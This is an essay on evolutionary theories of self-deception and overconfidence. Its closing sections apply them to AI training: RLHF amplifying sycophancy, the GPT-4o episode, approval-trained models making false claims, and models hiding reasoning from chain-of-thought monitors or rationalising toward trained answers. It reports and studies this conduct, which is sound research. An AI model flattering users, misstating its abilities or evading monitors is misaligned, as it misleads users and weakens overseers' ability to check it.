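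### A test for useful false beliefs

McKay and Dennett (2009), in *The Evolution of Misbelief*, set conditions that a false belief must meet to count as an adaptation. It must come from a belief-forming system that is working normally, which rules out most delusions. The person must believe it, not just act as if it were true to be on the safe side. And the false belief itself must have helped our ancestors.

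The last condition is the hardest to meet. A smoke detector that often goes off when someone burns toast is better than one that sometimes misses a fire. But the false alarms are not useful in themselves, since a detector that caught every fire without them would be better still. Similarly, selection might favour a mind that tends to expect success if trying and failing does little harm, but most of its false hopes would only be tolerable errors.

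McKay and Dennett thought that only positive illusions, of the candidates they surveyed, passed the test. They knew of no direct evidence for Trivers's theory, since the Munich experiments came later. In a preliminary study of McKay's, strangers met briefly and then played an anonymous game in which each could cooperate with the others or exploit them. Each player could double the stakes with one partner, and players were less likely to choose people who scored high on a self-deception questionnaire.

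McKay and Dennett support their case for positive illusions with a study in which 95 per cent of people rated their partner above the average partner in intelligence, attractiveness, warmth and humour. Such a belief might keep a couple together while their children are young. They also cite a study of gay men who had received an AIDS diagnosis about a year earlier, in the late 1980s. Those who most realistically accepted their death typically died nine months sooner, even after the researchers allowed for age, time since diagnosis, reported health and number of symptoms. But a man may accept that he is dying because he senses a decline that is not reflected in the number of symptoms. Wilson and Lynn (2010) call the case for positive illusions weak, and Millikan (2010), in *It is likely misbelief never has a function*, questions whether even they meet the conditions.

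### A side effect of useful abilities

Van Leeuwen's theory treats self-deception as a by-product of five features of the mind that are mostly useful for other reasons. People avoid discomfort, attend selectively to evidence, resist overturning settled beliefs, prefer simpler theories, and know that believing in success sometimes helps bring it about. In his example, Bob's girlfriend is about to leave him. The signs make Bob uncomfortable, so he attends to the few hints that she will stay and comes to believe that she will. On this account, selection need never have favoured self-deception, and could hardly have removed it without damaging abilities that a creature with limited time and memory needs.

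On this theory, people should deceive themselves whenever they have a strong wish and some room to ignore the evidence, even if they have nobody to fool. Van Leeuwen describes a nervous quarterback who persuades himself that his coach won't be angry if he plays badly. The belief calms him, but he might prefer other people to think the coach will be furious, because they would pity him. Lying can also benefit someone when self-deception would not. An early human who wants to keep the food by the river for himself should tell others that there is none, but he will go hungry if he believes it too.

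Van Leeuwen also cites a study in which students at the University of Waterloo predicted the future of their romantic relationships more optimistically and less accurately than their roommates and parents did. If the students were deceiving themselves, they had not convinced their roommates and parents.

These cases are stronger evidence against a mechanism that operates only when a lie would be useful than against a constant bias that is useful on average. Van Leeuwen's theory is also hard to refute, because one can trace almost any flattering belief to a wish.

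### Persuading oneself

In *Protesting too much*, a commentary on von Hippel and Trivers, McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec suggest that people may be the audience for their own self-deception. They object that the interpersonal account treats deception as a performance and ignores its moral drawbacks. They ask why, if smooth lying is so valuable, everyone isn't a psychopath. On their alternative account, self-deception benefits people by letting them mislead others while still thinking of themselves as good.

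In the self-signalling account, one part of the mind produces statements and another judges from them what sort of person is speaking. The two share information only through outward behaviour. When the claims worker tells himself each morning that he is among the best three, he gives the judging part evidence that it may discount as biased. He may continue anyway, because the judging part has no reason to doubt bad news. If he once admitted that he ranks fifteenth, it would believe him and his self-esteem would collapse.

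This explains why some people keep repeating flattering things about themselves that they do not seem to believe. It also predicts that people paid for accuracy would often reveal a humbler private estimate, whereas those who have convinced themselves would not change their answer. But like the theories that divide Sid in two, it depends on hidden parts of the mind for which there is little independent evidence.

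### Rational mistakes

People can also overrate themselves without wanting to. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), start from the fact that people know little about their own performance and even less about other people's.

Suppose a class expects to average 5 out of 10 on a quiz. The quiz turns out to be easy, everyone scores 8, and each student has the impression that she scored 8. Three things could explain why her impression is 3 points higher than she expected: the quiz was easy, she did better than the others, or her impression is wrong. If she had expected all three to vary by the same amount, she should attribute one point to each. Her estimate of her own score includes the points for an easy quiz and for doing better than the others, so it is 7. Her estimate of the others' scores includes only the point for an easy quiz, so it is 6. Every student therefore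 underestimates her own score but thinks she beat the rest.

If the quiz is hard and everyone scores 2, the same reasoning gives 3 for herself and 4 for the others. Everyone overestimates her own score and thinks she did worse than the rest. Vanity would raise people's estimates of both their score and their rank, but in this model the two move in opposite directions, and Moore and Healy found that pattern in earlier research and in their own experiment. People rate themselves below the median at juggling and riding a unicycle. Before a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon, participants in another study gave themselves an average chance of only 6 per cent of beating a fellow student. The quiz in Soldà and colleagues' online experiment was easy for the participants, so the model also explains why they underestimated their scores but overestimated their rank.

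Benoît and Dubra (2011), in *Apparent Overconfidence*, show that a survey in which most people call themselves better than average does not by itself show overconfidence. Suppose there are 50 good drivers and 50 bad ones, and each judges their own skill only by their accident record. If 10 per cent of the good drivers and 50 per cent of the bad ones have an accident, 70 drivers have none. Of those 70, 45 are good, so each can reasonably put their chance of being a good driver at 64 per cent. Seventy per cent of drivers are therefore justified in saying that they are probably in the better half. Only 5 of the other 30 are good, so those drivers should put their chance at 17 per cent.

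This undermines Taylor and Brown's argument that most people cannot be better than average, and so must be under an illusion. But it does not explain every survey result. If 60 per cent of students think they are probably in the top tenth for getting along with others, the average chance students give themselves of being there is at least 30 per cent, when it should be 10. Asking for probabilities also avoids the problem, because the drivers' estimates average exactly 50 per cent. The people in Munich averaged more than that even when they had not heard about the interviews, perhaps because they were vain or because the puzzles were easier than they expected.

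In *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013) designed stricter tests of whether rational updating could explain the effect. In two experiments with easy quizzes, more people overrated their rank than could have if they were rational and understood the quizzes well. The 2015 version compares participants with rational people who care only about money, so some participants may have bet on themselves because they enjoyed it, not because they were overconfident. Rational updating therefore explains a good part of the better-than-average effect, but probably not all of it.

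### Do people everywhere flatter themselves?

Most of this research took place in North America and Europe. In *Is There a Universal Need for Positive Self-Regard?* (1999), Steven Heine, Darrin Lehman and colleagues argued that the need to think well of oneself is largely Western. On a standard self-esteem questionnaire, nearly all Canadians of European descent scored above the midpoint, while Japanese scores clustered around it. Heine and colleagues described Japanese people as more inclined to look for their own shortcomings in order to correct them.

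Constantine Sedikides, Lowell Gaertner and Yoshiyasu Toguchi (2003) replied in *Pancultural Self-Enhancement* that people everywhere flatter themselves, but about different things. In their study, Americans overrated themselves on individualistic qualities, such as independence, and Japanese participants on collectivistic ones, such as loyalty. Both groups overrated themselves on the qualities they thought important. Two meta-analyses by Sedikides, Gaertner and Jack Vevea in 2005 supported this pattern, but Heine and others objected that the conclusion changed when they added studies the first analyses had left out.

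*In Search of East Asian Self-Enhancement* (2007), by Heine and Takeshi Hamamura, combined 91 cross-cultural comparisons. Westerners showed a self-serving bias of 0.87 standard deviations and East Asians almost none (−0.01). Asian Americans fell in between, at 0.52. East Asians did flatter themselves when asked to compare themselves with the average person. Heine and Hamamura distrust this method because people tend to rate almost any individual above the average of a group, but Sedikides and colleagues defend it.

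Some of the difference may come from modesty in what people say. In an experiment by Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues (2012), Japanese participants tended to rate their test performance below average when nothing depended on the answer, but above average when they could earn money by being right. If modesty explains this change, Japanese participants managed their impressions by hiding a favourable self-view.

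An adaptation can depend on circumstances. Skin thickens only where something rubs it, and selection could likewise have made people ready to adopt whatever self-view their neighbours reward. Sedikides and colleagues found that people are most biased about the qualities their culture values. The interpersonal account predicts this, but so does the comfort account, because people also want to have the qualities their culture admires. If Heine is right that East Asians hardly flatter themselves even in private, then people don't need a fixed tendency to overrate themselves to comfort themselves or persuade others. Anyone who thinks self-flattery is an adaptation would have to say that selection favoured a flexible ability, which is harder to tell apart from ordinary learning.

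### Why an announced audience matters

The rival theories explain many findings as well as the interpersonal account does. The claims worker who blames a badly designed form while driving home alone may be comforting himself, keeping up his motivation or avoiding painful thoughts. Most people's belief that they drive well may be based on their accident records, and self-views and reputations may be linked in the London tutorials because both reflect real ability.

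The rise in private confidence before the Munich interviews is harder for these alternatives to explain. The announcement of the interviews told participants nothing about their scores, so rational updating predicts no rise. The comfort account doesn't explain why the rise seemed largest among people who think confidence impresses interviewers. Self-signalling predicts a larger rise among people who dislike lying, which the researchers did not find. Contestants might have become more confident to keep themselves motivated, but each interview lasted only a few seconds, and the belief that changed was about a test they had already finished.

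Van Leeuwen's theory explains the result better. Contestants wanted 15 euros, and those planning to claim a high score had a reason to think about the puzzles they had solved. The interview would then matter because it gave them a wish and something to rehearse, as an assigned side does for a debater. Trivers could accept all of this. He and Van Leeuwen disagree about why human minds work this way, and an experiment on living people can hardly settle that.

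In the experiment with misleading coloured balls, contestants whose confidence rose by luck got better ratings from interviewers, which the by-product theory does not predict. A flattering belief can therefore benefit its holder through its effect on others, even if it began as a side effect. This fits the weaker possibility, which Van Leeuwen allows, that such benefits kept selection from removing the by-product.

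## When would social selection favour an accurate self-model instead?

A flattering belief about oneself can help on one occasion, as it did in the Munich interviews. Whether a bias towards such beliefs would spread through a population also depends on how often people meet, how much their mistakes harm them and what everyone else believes about themselves. Biologists study this with mathematical models in which more successful strategies become more common. In one influential model, overconfidence spreads even though it deceives nobody.

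### Two rivals and a prize

*The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2011) models two individuals who find a resource, such as a carcass, worth r to whoever gets it. If only one claims it, that individual gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger one gets the resource. If neither claims it, neither gains anything.

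Each individual claims the prize if he thinks he is stronger than his opponent. He misjudges his opponent's strength by a fixed amount ε, and is equally likely to guess too high or too low. He also adds a bias k when judging his own strength. This bias is zero for an accurate individual, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one.

Suppose everyone is accurate except one individual, who is very slightly overconfident. His bias changes his decision only when he would otherwise have just held back, which happens in two equally common situations:

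- He has overestimated his opponent and is really the stronger by about ε. Half the time the opponent has underestimated him and also claims the prize, so he wins a fight and gets r − c. Otherwise the opponent backs off and he gets r. On average he gains r − c/2.
- He has underestimated his opponent and is really the weaker by about ε. The opponent always claims the prize, so he loses a fight and pays c.

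The two results add up to r − 3c/2, so slight overconfidence beats accuracy when r/c is greater than 3/2. If the prize is worth 20 and fighting takes 10 from him, he gains 15 in the first situation and loses 10 in the second, for a net gain of 5. If the prize is worth only 2, he loses 3 in the first and 10 in the second. By the same reasoning, slight underconfidence beats accuracy when r/c is below 1/3.

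Johnson and Fowler found that when r/c, the ratio of the prize's value to the loss from fighting, is above 3/2, the only stable population is one in which everyone overestimates themselves by exactly ε. Below 1/3, an underconfident population is stable. In between, a mixture of overconfident and underconfident people can persist, with two thirds of them overconfident when r equals c. An accurate population can also survive in this range, but only if people judge their opponents fairly well. When Johnson and Fowler let the size of the errors follow a bell curve, overconfidence took over at a ratio of only about 0.7, and accuracy was stable at only one value of the ratio.

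Overconfidence can spread even though it lowers everyone's average payoff. Suppose the prize is 20, a fight costs 10, and overconfident individuals overestimate themselves by one standard deviation of the difference in strength between two individuals. In an accurate population, people average 6.6. A single overconfident newcomer averages 8.5, so overconfidence spreads. Once everyone is overconfident, they fight in 48 per cent of encounters instead of 17, and average 5.2. Yet anyone who went back to an accurate view would average only 3.3, because he would give way to rivals he could have beaten.

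Trivers's mechanism plays no part in this model. Opponents react to each other's strength and never learn how confident anyone is, so a false belief helps its holder only by changing the holder's own decisions. Johnson and Fowler point this out and conclude that overconfidence could be useful whether or not it also helps people bluff.

In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013) distinguish biased beliefs, which can lead to the best possible behaviour, from biased behaviour, which by definition is not the best. They find both Johnson and Fowler's proposal and Trivers's incomplete. Individuals in Johnson and Fowler's model consider only who is stronger and ignore the value of the prize and the cost of a fight. Overconfidence may help them merely because it compensates for these omissions.

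Johnson and Fowler answer that a simple bias might take a brain less effort than a full calculation, and Johnson et al. (2013) also defend such biases as adaptive solutions to problems our ancestors faced. But if people became overconfident for this reason, they should be overconfident mainly when success would bring a lot and failure would do little harm. The philosopher Anneli Jefferson argues that some of the evidence contradicts this prediction.

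### Rivals who bluff

Byrne and Kurland (2001), in *Self-deception in an Evolutionary Game*, had already modelled the mechanism that Johnson and Fowler left out. They wanted to test Trivers's theory against the neurologist V. S. Ramachandran's objection that self-deception would do more harm than good. They used the hawk–dove game, in which two animals contest a resource and each either fights or gives way. Each player has a "hunger" module, which assesses what it stands to gain by competing, and a "fear" module, which assesses what it stands to lose. When the two disagree, the player is ambivalent. Types of player differ in how they resolve this ambivalence, and self-deceiving types do so by changing their beliefs. Before committing themselves, the players display to each other and revise their beliefs based on what they see.

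The self-deceiving types did better than the type that did not deceive itself, which supports Trivers. Byrne and Kurland also examined how far this result depended on how well the players could discriminate and on how strongly one player's display influenced the other's beliefs. The second condition matters most here, because players gain nothing by believing their own displays if nobody else takes those displays seriously.

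In *Self-deception can evolve under appropriate costs*, Ramírez and Marshall (2015) changed Johnson and Fowler's contest so that individuals do consider the value of the resource (r) and the cost of fighting (c). One individual owns the resource and another challenges him for it. In the simplest version, the challenger always fights, nobody bluffs, and the owner fights back only if he thinks his chance of winning is greater than c/r.

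In this model, a valuable prize favours underrating oneself. If the prize is worth four times the cost of a fight, the owner resists whenever he thinks his chance of winning is above 25 per cent. But the stronger individual always wins, so he should fight only weaker challengers, and his rule leads him to fight some who are stronger. With an error as large as in the earlier example, he does best if he underrates himself by about 0.67 of a standard deviation. If the prize is worth only 1.5 times the cost, he gives in too easily and should overrate himself by about 0.43. An accurate view is best when the prize is worth exactly twice the cost. Johnson and Fowler's model instead favours overconfidence when prizes are large, so we can learn little about people from either result unless we know how people decide.

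In Ramírez and Marshall's full model, each individual has two biases, one in how strong he believes he is and one in how strong he appears to others. Someone whose biases are equal believes his own bluff, and someone whose biases differ is a conscious deceiver. Conscious deceivers bear a penalty that grows with the gap between the two biases, which represents the mental effort of lying. Everyone who gives a false impression, sincerely or not, bears a second penalty that grows with the size of the exaggeration. Without this second penalty, bluffs and the allowances others make for them could grow without limit.

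Ramírez and Marshall simulated populations of 500 for 5,000 generations. When the prize was large compared with the harm from a fight and individuals were bad at judging one another, they evolved to deceive themselves about as much as they deceived others. When the prize was large but individuals judged one another well, conscious deceivers could compete, because the benefit of acting on the truth then justified the effort of hiding it.

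Of these models, this one comes closest to Trivers's theory, but Ramírez and Marshall assumed that lying is more demanding than self-deception, and experiments on mental effort support that only weakly. Their rivals also never gain a reputation, because each individual meets one opponent per generation and nobody else learns what happened.

### Being good as the safest way to look good

A rival only needs to know whether he would lose a fight, but someone choosing a partner has to rely on that person afterwards. Suppose Hanna and Jon are both average trackers. Hanna knows this and promises to find game on some days, while Jon overrates himself and promises it on most. The best hunters will choose Jon first, but drop him when he keeps coming back with nothing. By then, the hunters who would have suited him may have already taken on Hanna. Partner choice can therefore favour people who know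 what they can deliver.

The economist Robert Frank, in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), explains how partner choice could favour honesty even when nobody can check. He describes two people who want to open a restaurant together and could each cheat the other without getting caught. If both care only about money, each expects the other to cheat and the restaurant never opens. A person who would feel too guilty to cheat is a valuable partner if others can recognise her. Frank argues that they can, because real feelings show in a person's face and voice in ways that are hard to fake. He and his colleagues later found that strangers who had talked for half an hour predicted better than chance who would cheat them in a game played once for money.

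Frank's and Trivers's arguments both need listeners to read sincerity from a person's manner, so people's poor performance in lie-detection experiments is awkward for both. Frank also has to deal with Trivers's self-deceiver, who sincerely believes that he would never cheat and looks just as trustworthy as a person with a conscience, but takes the money when he needs it. A partner can tell the two apart only by their past behaviour. Frank himself expects some cheats to survive, because people have less reason to watch closely as honesty becomes more common.

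Dan Sperber and Nicolas Baumard (2012), in *Moral Reputation*, give more weight to past conduct. They ask how someone could best earn a good reputation among people who watch him, talk about him and choose whom to work with. If he behaved well only when he would be seen, he would have to judge correctly every time whether anyone was watching or might find out. Alexander's conscience, which estimates the risk of each temptation, would face the same task. One mistake could destroy a reputation built up over years, and hesitating before doing the right thing would also reveal that he was calculating. Sperber and Baumard conclude that the safest way to look good is usually to be good, and that selection could have given people a sincere wish to behave morally because that wish improved their reputation.

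Experiments on cheating partly fit this view. *The science of honesty* (Shalvi, Levine and colleagues, 2025) reviews 15 years of research in which people could usually earn more by lying with no risk of discovery. Many lied less than they could have, and some refused to tell a single lie for 150 euros. People who cared only about getting caught would have taken the money. But many participants still lied a little, so they did not behave as if they were always being watched.

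If Sperber and Baumard are right, someone can correctly call himself trustworthy even though his trustworthiness evolved to impress others. In that case, selection has made the flattering description true by changing how he behaves. But this works only for qualities that people can change by wanting to. The claims worker could decide to stop cutting corners, but he couldn't move from fifteenth place to third by the next appraisal just by wanting to.

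### Living up to a description

Some philosophers think that people routinely make their self-descriptions true. In *Is "Self-Knowledge" an Empirical Problem?*, Victoria McGeer (1996) asks why people seem to know their own minds better than others do, even though psychologists have shown that they often misjudge themselves. She answers that when people say what they want or intend, they also commit themselves to acting that way. If Anna tells her friends that she loves hiking, they will invite her, and if she always refuses, they will ask why. She can then start hiking or stop saying that she loves it. Either way, her words and actions will come to agree, even if she never discovered a love of hiking through introspection.

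Tadeusz Zawidzki's *Mindshaping* (2013) puts this into an evolutionary account. Working out someone's beliefs and desires from scratch is very hard, because many combinations would explain the same behaviour. Zawidzki argues that people can coordinate because they first make one another more alike and predictable, through imitation, teaching, the enforcement of norms and descriptions of themselves that others hold them to. On this view, selection favoured self-descriptions that people could live up to, because people can't plan joint activities such as hunts with someone whose behaviour bears no relation to how he describes himself.

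This changes what accuracy means for a self-model, because a description can be wrong when a person gives it and right a month later. The worker might tell his manager that he always reads the file before closing a case, when he often doesn't. If the manager occasionally asks what a file contained, the worker has a reason to start reading them.

He could also protect the description without changing what he does, by telling himself that skimming counts as reading. Shalvi and colleagues describe a study in which participants rolled a die that only they could see and earned one to six dollars, depending on the number they reported. Participants who rolled once lied very little. Others rolled three times, although only the first roll counted, and they lied more, as if having seen a six made it less dishonest to report one. In a meta-analysis covering 44,390 people, those who rolled several times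 also reported higher numbers than those who rolled once, but that comparison was not randomised, and online experiments have had mixed results. People who want to think of themselves as honest therefore behave better than they need to, but they lower the standard when they find an excuse.

McGeer and Zawidzki's mechanism makes people's self-descriptions accurate only if someone notices when their conduct doesn't match and refuses to accept their excuses. A person who thinks well of himself in private, with nobody to hold him to it, has much less reason to improve.

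### What decides between accuracy and flattery

Several commentators on von Hippel and Trivers objected that other people check what we claim about ourselves. Ramírez and Marshall attribute a version of this objection to Ulrich Frey, Eckart Voland and David Funder. A fighter who pretends to be stronger than he is may scare off some opponents, but one will eventually challenge him, and he may then lose more than he gained from all his bluffs. McKay and colleagues add that people who insist too strongly on their own virtue arouse suspicion, which gives listeners a reason to check.

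One popular explanation of honest signals in biology is that they take more resources than a weak animal has, so it cannot fake them. Számadó and Penn (2015), in *Why does costly signalling evolve?*, describe this idea as controversial. It would not apply well to self-descriptions anyway, because saying "I'm a good tracker" takes almost no effort. If such claims are honest, the main reason must be what happens to the speaker afterwards.

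The inequality used earlier to compare self-deception with lying treats each encounter as complete in itself. To compare a flattering self-model with an accurate one, we need to add time. Suppose two people would normally meet n times, and each meeting is worth v to someone who describes himself accurately. Someone who sincerely overrates himself gets an extra b per meeting until his partner learns the truth, after m meetings. If the partner then leaves, he spends a share x of the remaining meetings without anyone to work with. He may also suffer a further penalty F, such as a fine or a bad name. Finally, acting on his false belief costs him e per meeting throughout. Flattery beats accuracy when

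mb > x(n − m)v + F + ne.

The left side is what he gains by impressing his partner. The right side is the sum of the lost partnership, the penalty and the harm his own decisions cause him. If the partner never learns the truth, m equals n and only the last of these terms remains.

Let v = 5, b = 2, e = 0.2 and F = 0. A man who meets a stranger once, and whose claim the stranger can't check, gains 2 and loses 0.2, so he benefits from flattering himself. Suppose instead that he meets the same person 50 times and the truth comes out after ten meetings. If the partner can't leave, he gains 20 and loses 10, so he is still 10 ahead of an accurate person. If the partner leaves and he is alone for half of the other 40 meetings, he loses another 100 and ends up 90 behind. A higher cost of acting on the false belief can also make self-flattery a net loss. At 0.5 per meeting, he loses 5 overall even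 if the partner has to stay.

Freedom to change partners hurts the self-flatterer if his partners can leave him, but it also lets him leave them. If he moves to somebody new every ten meetings, just before the truth comes out, he gains 100 and loses 10, as he would if nobody ever found out. Partner choice therefore favours accuracy only if new partners hear about his past failures. In a small band, a companion's complaint would reach everyone by evening, but in a city, or in a trade where people change jobs every year, it may never reach the next employer.

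| Condition | An accurate self-model does better when | A flattering self-model does better when |
|---|---|---|
| How soon others can check a claim (m) | they learn the facts early | they learn them late or never |
| Repeated or one-off contact (n) | many dealings remain after the truth comes out | people meet once or only a few times |
| Freedom to change partners (x) | partners can leave, and others hear why | partners have to stay, or he can move on to people who have not heard |
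| Penalty for exposure (F) | others punish or avoid him even if he was sincere | others forgive him or do not care |
| Cost of acting on the false belief (e) | he bases important decisions on it | it affects little besides what he says |

Shalvi and colleagues treat enforcement as the chance of detection multiplied by the severity of the punishment, and report that in studies of crime the chance of detection matters more. If the same is true of claims about oneself, checking claims earlier would improve accuracy more than punishing false ones more harshly. Earlier checking would also help where punishment fails, as in the laboratory groups that kept respecting people after their overconfidence was revealed.

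There is little direct evidence for the table. Shalvi and colleagues point out that most research on honesty has studied people who act alone and whose lies nobody could detect, so it leaves out repeated contact, penalties and the choice of partners. Neither Johnson and Fowler nor Ramírez and Marshall have modelled a population in which people gain reputations and choose whom to work with. Such a model might show that accurate and flattering self-views persist side by side, because the more people describe themselves accurately, the less anyone needs to check others' claims.

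The inequality also assumes that partners lose something when a claim turns out to be false, but some partners gain. In one study that Shalvi and colleagues describe, people could earn more only if they lied together, and about a fifth of the 2,716 participants lied as much as they could. A salesman's employer may likewise prefer someone who sincerely overrates the product and himself, because the customers bear the cost. Partner choice then selects for flattery, even if the employer knows the truth and the two work together for a long time.

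The conditions can also vary from one belief to another in the same person. The claims worker's speed is on record, but hardly anyone can check whether he helped a new colleague out of kindness or because the manager was in the room. He should therefore be more accurate about his work than about his motives, as Trivers's theory also predicts.

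## What in the training of an AI could reward a flattering self-model?

A chatbot tells millions of people what it can do, how sure it is and why it gave an answer. Training on their approval could give it a flattering self-model, depending on much the same conditions as in human groups. These include whether the audience can check the claims, whether a knowing lie harms the speaker, and whether anyone rewards accuracy for its own sake.

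### From ratings to habits

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's next steps. The model learns from ideal responses written by people or other models, and then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes answers, reward signals score them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. Before a release, OpenAI also tries the new version on a small number of users and looks at their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how much they use it.

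Approval can therefore shape a model during training and then help decide which version the public gets. This is a kind of social selection, although models have no offspring. Reinforcement learning resembles a person learning from other people's approval, while choosing between versions is closer to evolution because the developer keeps one and drops the other.

People cannot rate millions of answers, so developers often train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people would prefer. In the usual formula, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

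1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)),

where a and b are the rewards for the two answers. Suppose people prefer a boastful answer to a modest one 55 per cent of the time. The rewards then differ by ln(55/45), or about 0.20. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses an idealised form of this training, in which a number β sets how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and sycophancy means flattering or agreeing with users when they are wrong.) Training multiplies the odds of the boastful answer by (55/45)^β. If the untrained model has only these two answers and boasts 30 per cent of the time, it will boast 34 per cent of the time when β is 1, 54 per cent when β is 5 and 76 per cent when β is 10. A slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in the model.

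### What users approved of

After an update in April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o model in ChatGPT flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the release, the update did well in the company's standard tests and users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and began restoring the old version three days after completing the rollout.

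In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Such feedback could reward a flattering self-model, just as narcissists make their best impression on people who have only just met them.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) mentions that some datasets reward a confident guess more than an honest admission of uncertainty. A model trained on such data would learn to overstate how much it knows. This puts more direct pressure on the self-model than the training that led GPT-4o to flatter its users.

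Human raters may be only partly to blame for sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between answers, using an automated grader to rate how far each answer agreed with the user. The grader agreed with most human labellers on 92 per cent of 299 test examples. In a collection from the AI company Anthropic, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5 per cent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two answers, and 1.5 points in a collection from five countries. Some of this preference is reasonable, since users are often right. But when users made mistaken moral claims, Chatbot Arena's voters still favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while people in the five-country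 collection slightly favoured disagreement.

When users made contested claims about the nature of AI, people tended to prefer the more agreeable answer in Anthropic's collection (by 11.1 points) and on Chatbot Arena (by 12.1), but not in the five-country collection (−3.2). A model trained on the first two could learn to describe itself as whatever the user thinks an AI is. That would not always be flattering, because the model would also agree with a user who thinks chatbots understand nothing.

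Developers also use language models as judges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make an automated judge favour sycophancy. They trained a small model under instructions that either emphasised or suppressed these values. After 1,000 steps, the versions trained with emphasis agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. Values picked at random sometimes raised this rate and sometimes lowered it.

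Placing a profile of the user directly before the question had the largest effect, raising inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models without further training. The Munich contestants also adjusted to the prospect of an audience, but they knew nothing about their interviewers, whereas a profile gives a model information about what the user may want to hear. But a conversation with somebody other than the user also increased inappropriate agreement, so the models were not simply matching their answers to the user's tastes.

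### Customers who cannot check

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when models compete for an audience that sees only their messages. Two small models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Another language model played twenty readers with different biographies, who compared two versions of each message. The researchers trained the models on the versions most readers preferred. In a second method, the models also learned to predict the readers' comments.

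The trained models won between 50 and 57.5 per cent of comparisons with their untrained versions. People also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 cases. A stronger model compared the messages with their sources and found more false or harmful content in the trained models' messages than in the untrained models' messages in nine of ten combinations of model and type of problem. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the source description did not mention silicone.

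El and Zou emphasise relative increases, which make some changes look larger than they are. They report a 14 per cent rise in misleading sales pitches from one version of Llama, but the rate rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent of 1,024 pitches, or about three more. The untrained model's rate had varied between 1.76 and 2.54 per cent across three separate checks. The change in Qwen's social media posts is harder to dismiss, since false claims rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, or from about 17 posts to 49, though Llama's false claims fell in the same task.

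El and Zou repeated the experiments with simulated readers defined by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric again became more common. False claims in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. El and Zou point out that real users might know the facts and penalise fabrication. Early checking should favour accuracy, as in human groups.

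The models in this study were promoting products, candidates and stories. Some campaign statements were in the first person, but "I" referred to the candidate. The experiment shows that training for approval can make a model's claims less accurate, but it doesn't show how such training affects the model's claims about itself.

### A liar without nerves

Trivers's theory depends on signs of deception such as a rise in vocal pitch or sweaty hands, which a user cannot notice in a language model's text. If users disbelieve the model's knowing lies and its sincere errors equally often, then p = q in the earlier inequality, and the model would gain nothing by believing its own claims.

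Lying might still be harder for a model in another way. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which honesty meant losing something, such as a raise if they admitted that a colleague did the work. The models recommended honesty more often when they reasoned first. Their dishonest recommendations were also more likely than their honest ones to change when the researchers reworded the question, asked for another answer or added noise to the model's internal activity. This instability could hinder lying in models as mental effort does in people, although the models were giving advice, not lying about themselves.

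Developers can also look for signs that users never see. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering, and a second model can monitor it. Probes, small programs trained to read information from a model's internal activity, may reveal when a statement conflicts with information the model has stored.

These signs are not always clear. When Yuan and colleagues cut off the reasoning just before it revealed the decision, another model identified 97 per cent of the cases that ended in honesty but only 53 per cent of those that ended in deception, about the same as guessing. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models find it hard to control their written reasoning, which should make it harder for them to hide things there. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability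 across the model lifecycle?* predicted that the signal from written reasoning would weaken, because more capable models can do more without writing their reasoning down and some kinds of training increase their control over it.

A lie detector could create a pressure towards self-deception that users do not. Suppose it flags 60 per cent of a model's knowing falsehoods but only 10 per cent of its sincere errors, and developers penalise whatever it flags. With the earlier values of G = 10 and L = 5, a sincere falsehood has an advantage of 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 over a lie, compared with 1.33 for people facing strangers in a laboratory. A good lie detector might reward self-deception more than human listeners do, if the developers have no other way to check the claims. The numbers are invented, and a model might instead learn to tell the truth or to evade the detector. Howe and Carroll note in *The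 Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) that penalising visible bad reasoning can lead models to hide it.

### Reasoning towards a trained answer

Howe and Carroll's experiments suggest that a model's reasoning can become misleading even when nobody penalises that reasoning. They used reinforcement learning to train five copies of a small Llama model. One copy earned rewards for complying with harmful requests, and the other four for always recommending the safer option, the riskier option, the immediate payoff or the later payoff, respectively. The researchers then gave each copy written principles that required the opposite of what it had learned.

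As training went on, the copies followed the principles less and wrote more reasoning that twisted them. One model justified writing a racist essay by arguing that it would make people angry, raise awareness and so help to combat racism. Another, told to choose the greatest long-term benefit, took the immediate payoff and wrote about the alternative, "I may not even need it in a year". A larger model scored how far each piece of reasoning seemed to work towards a predetermined conclusion. A researcher also scored 50 of the examples, and the two scores were within one point on a five-point scale for 46 of them.

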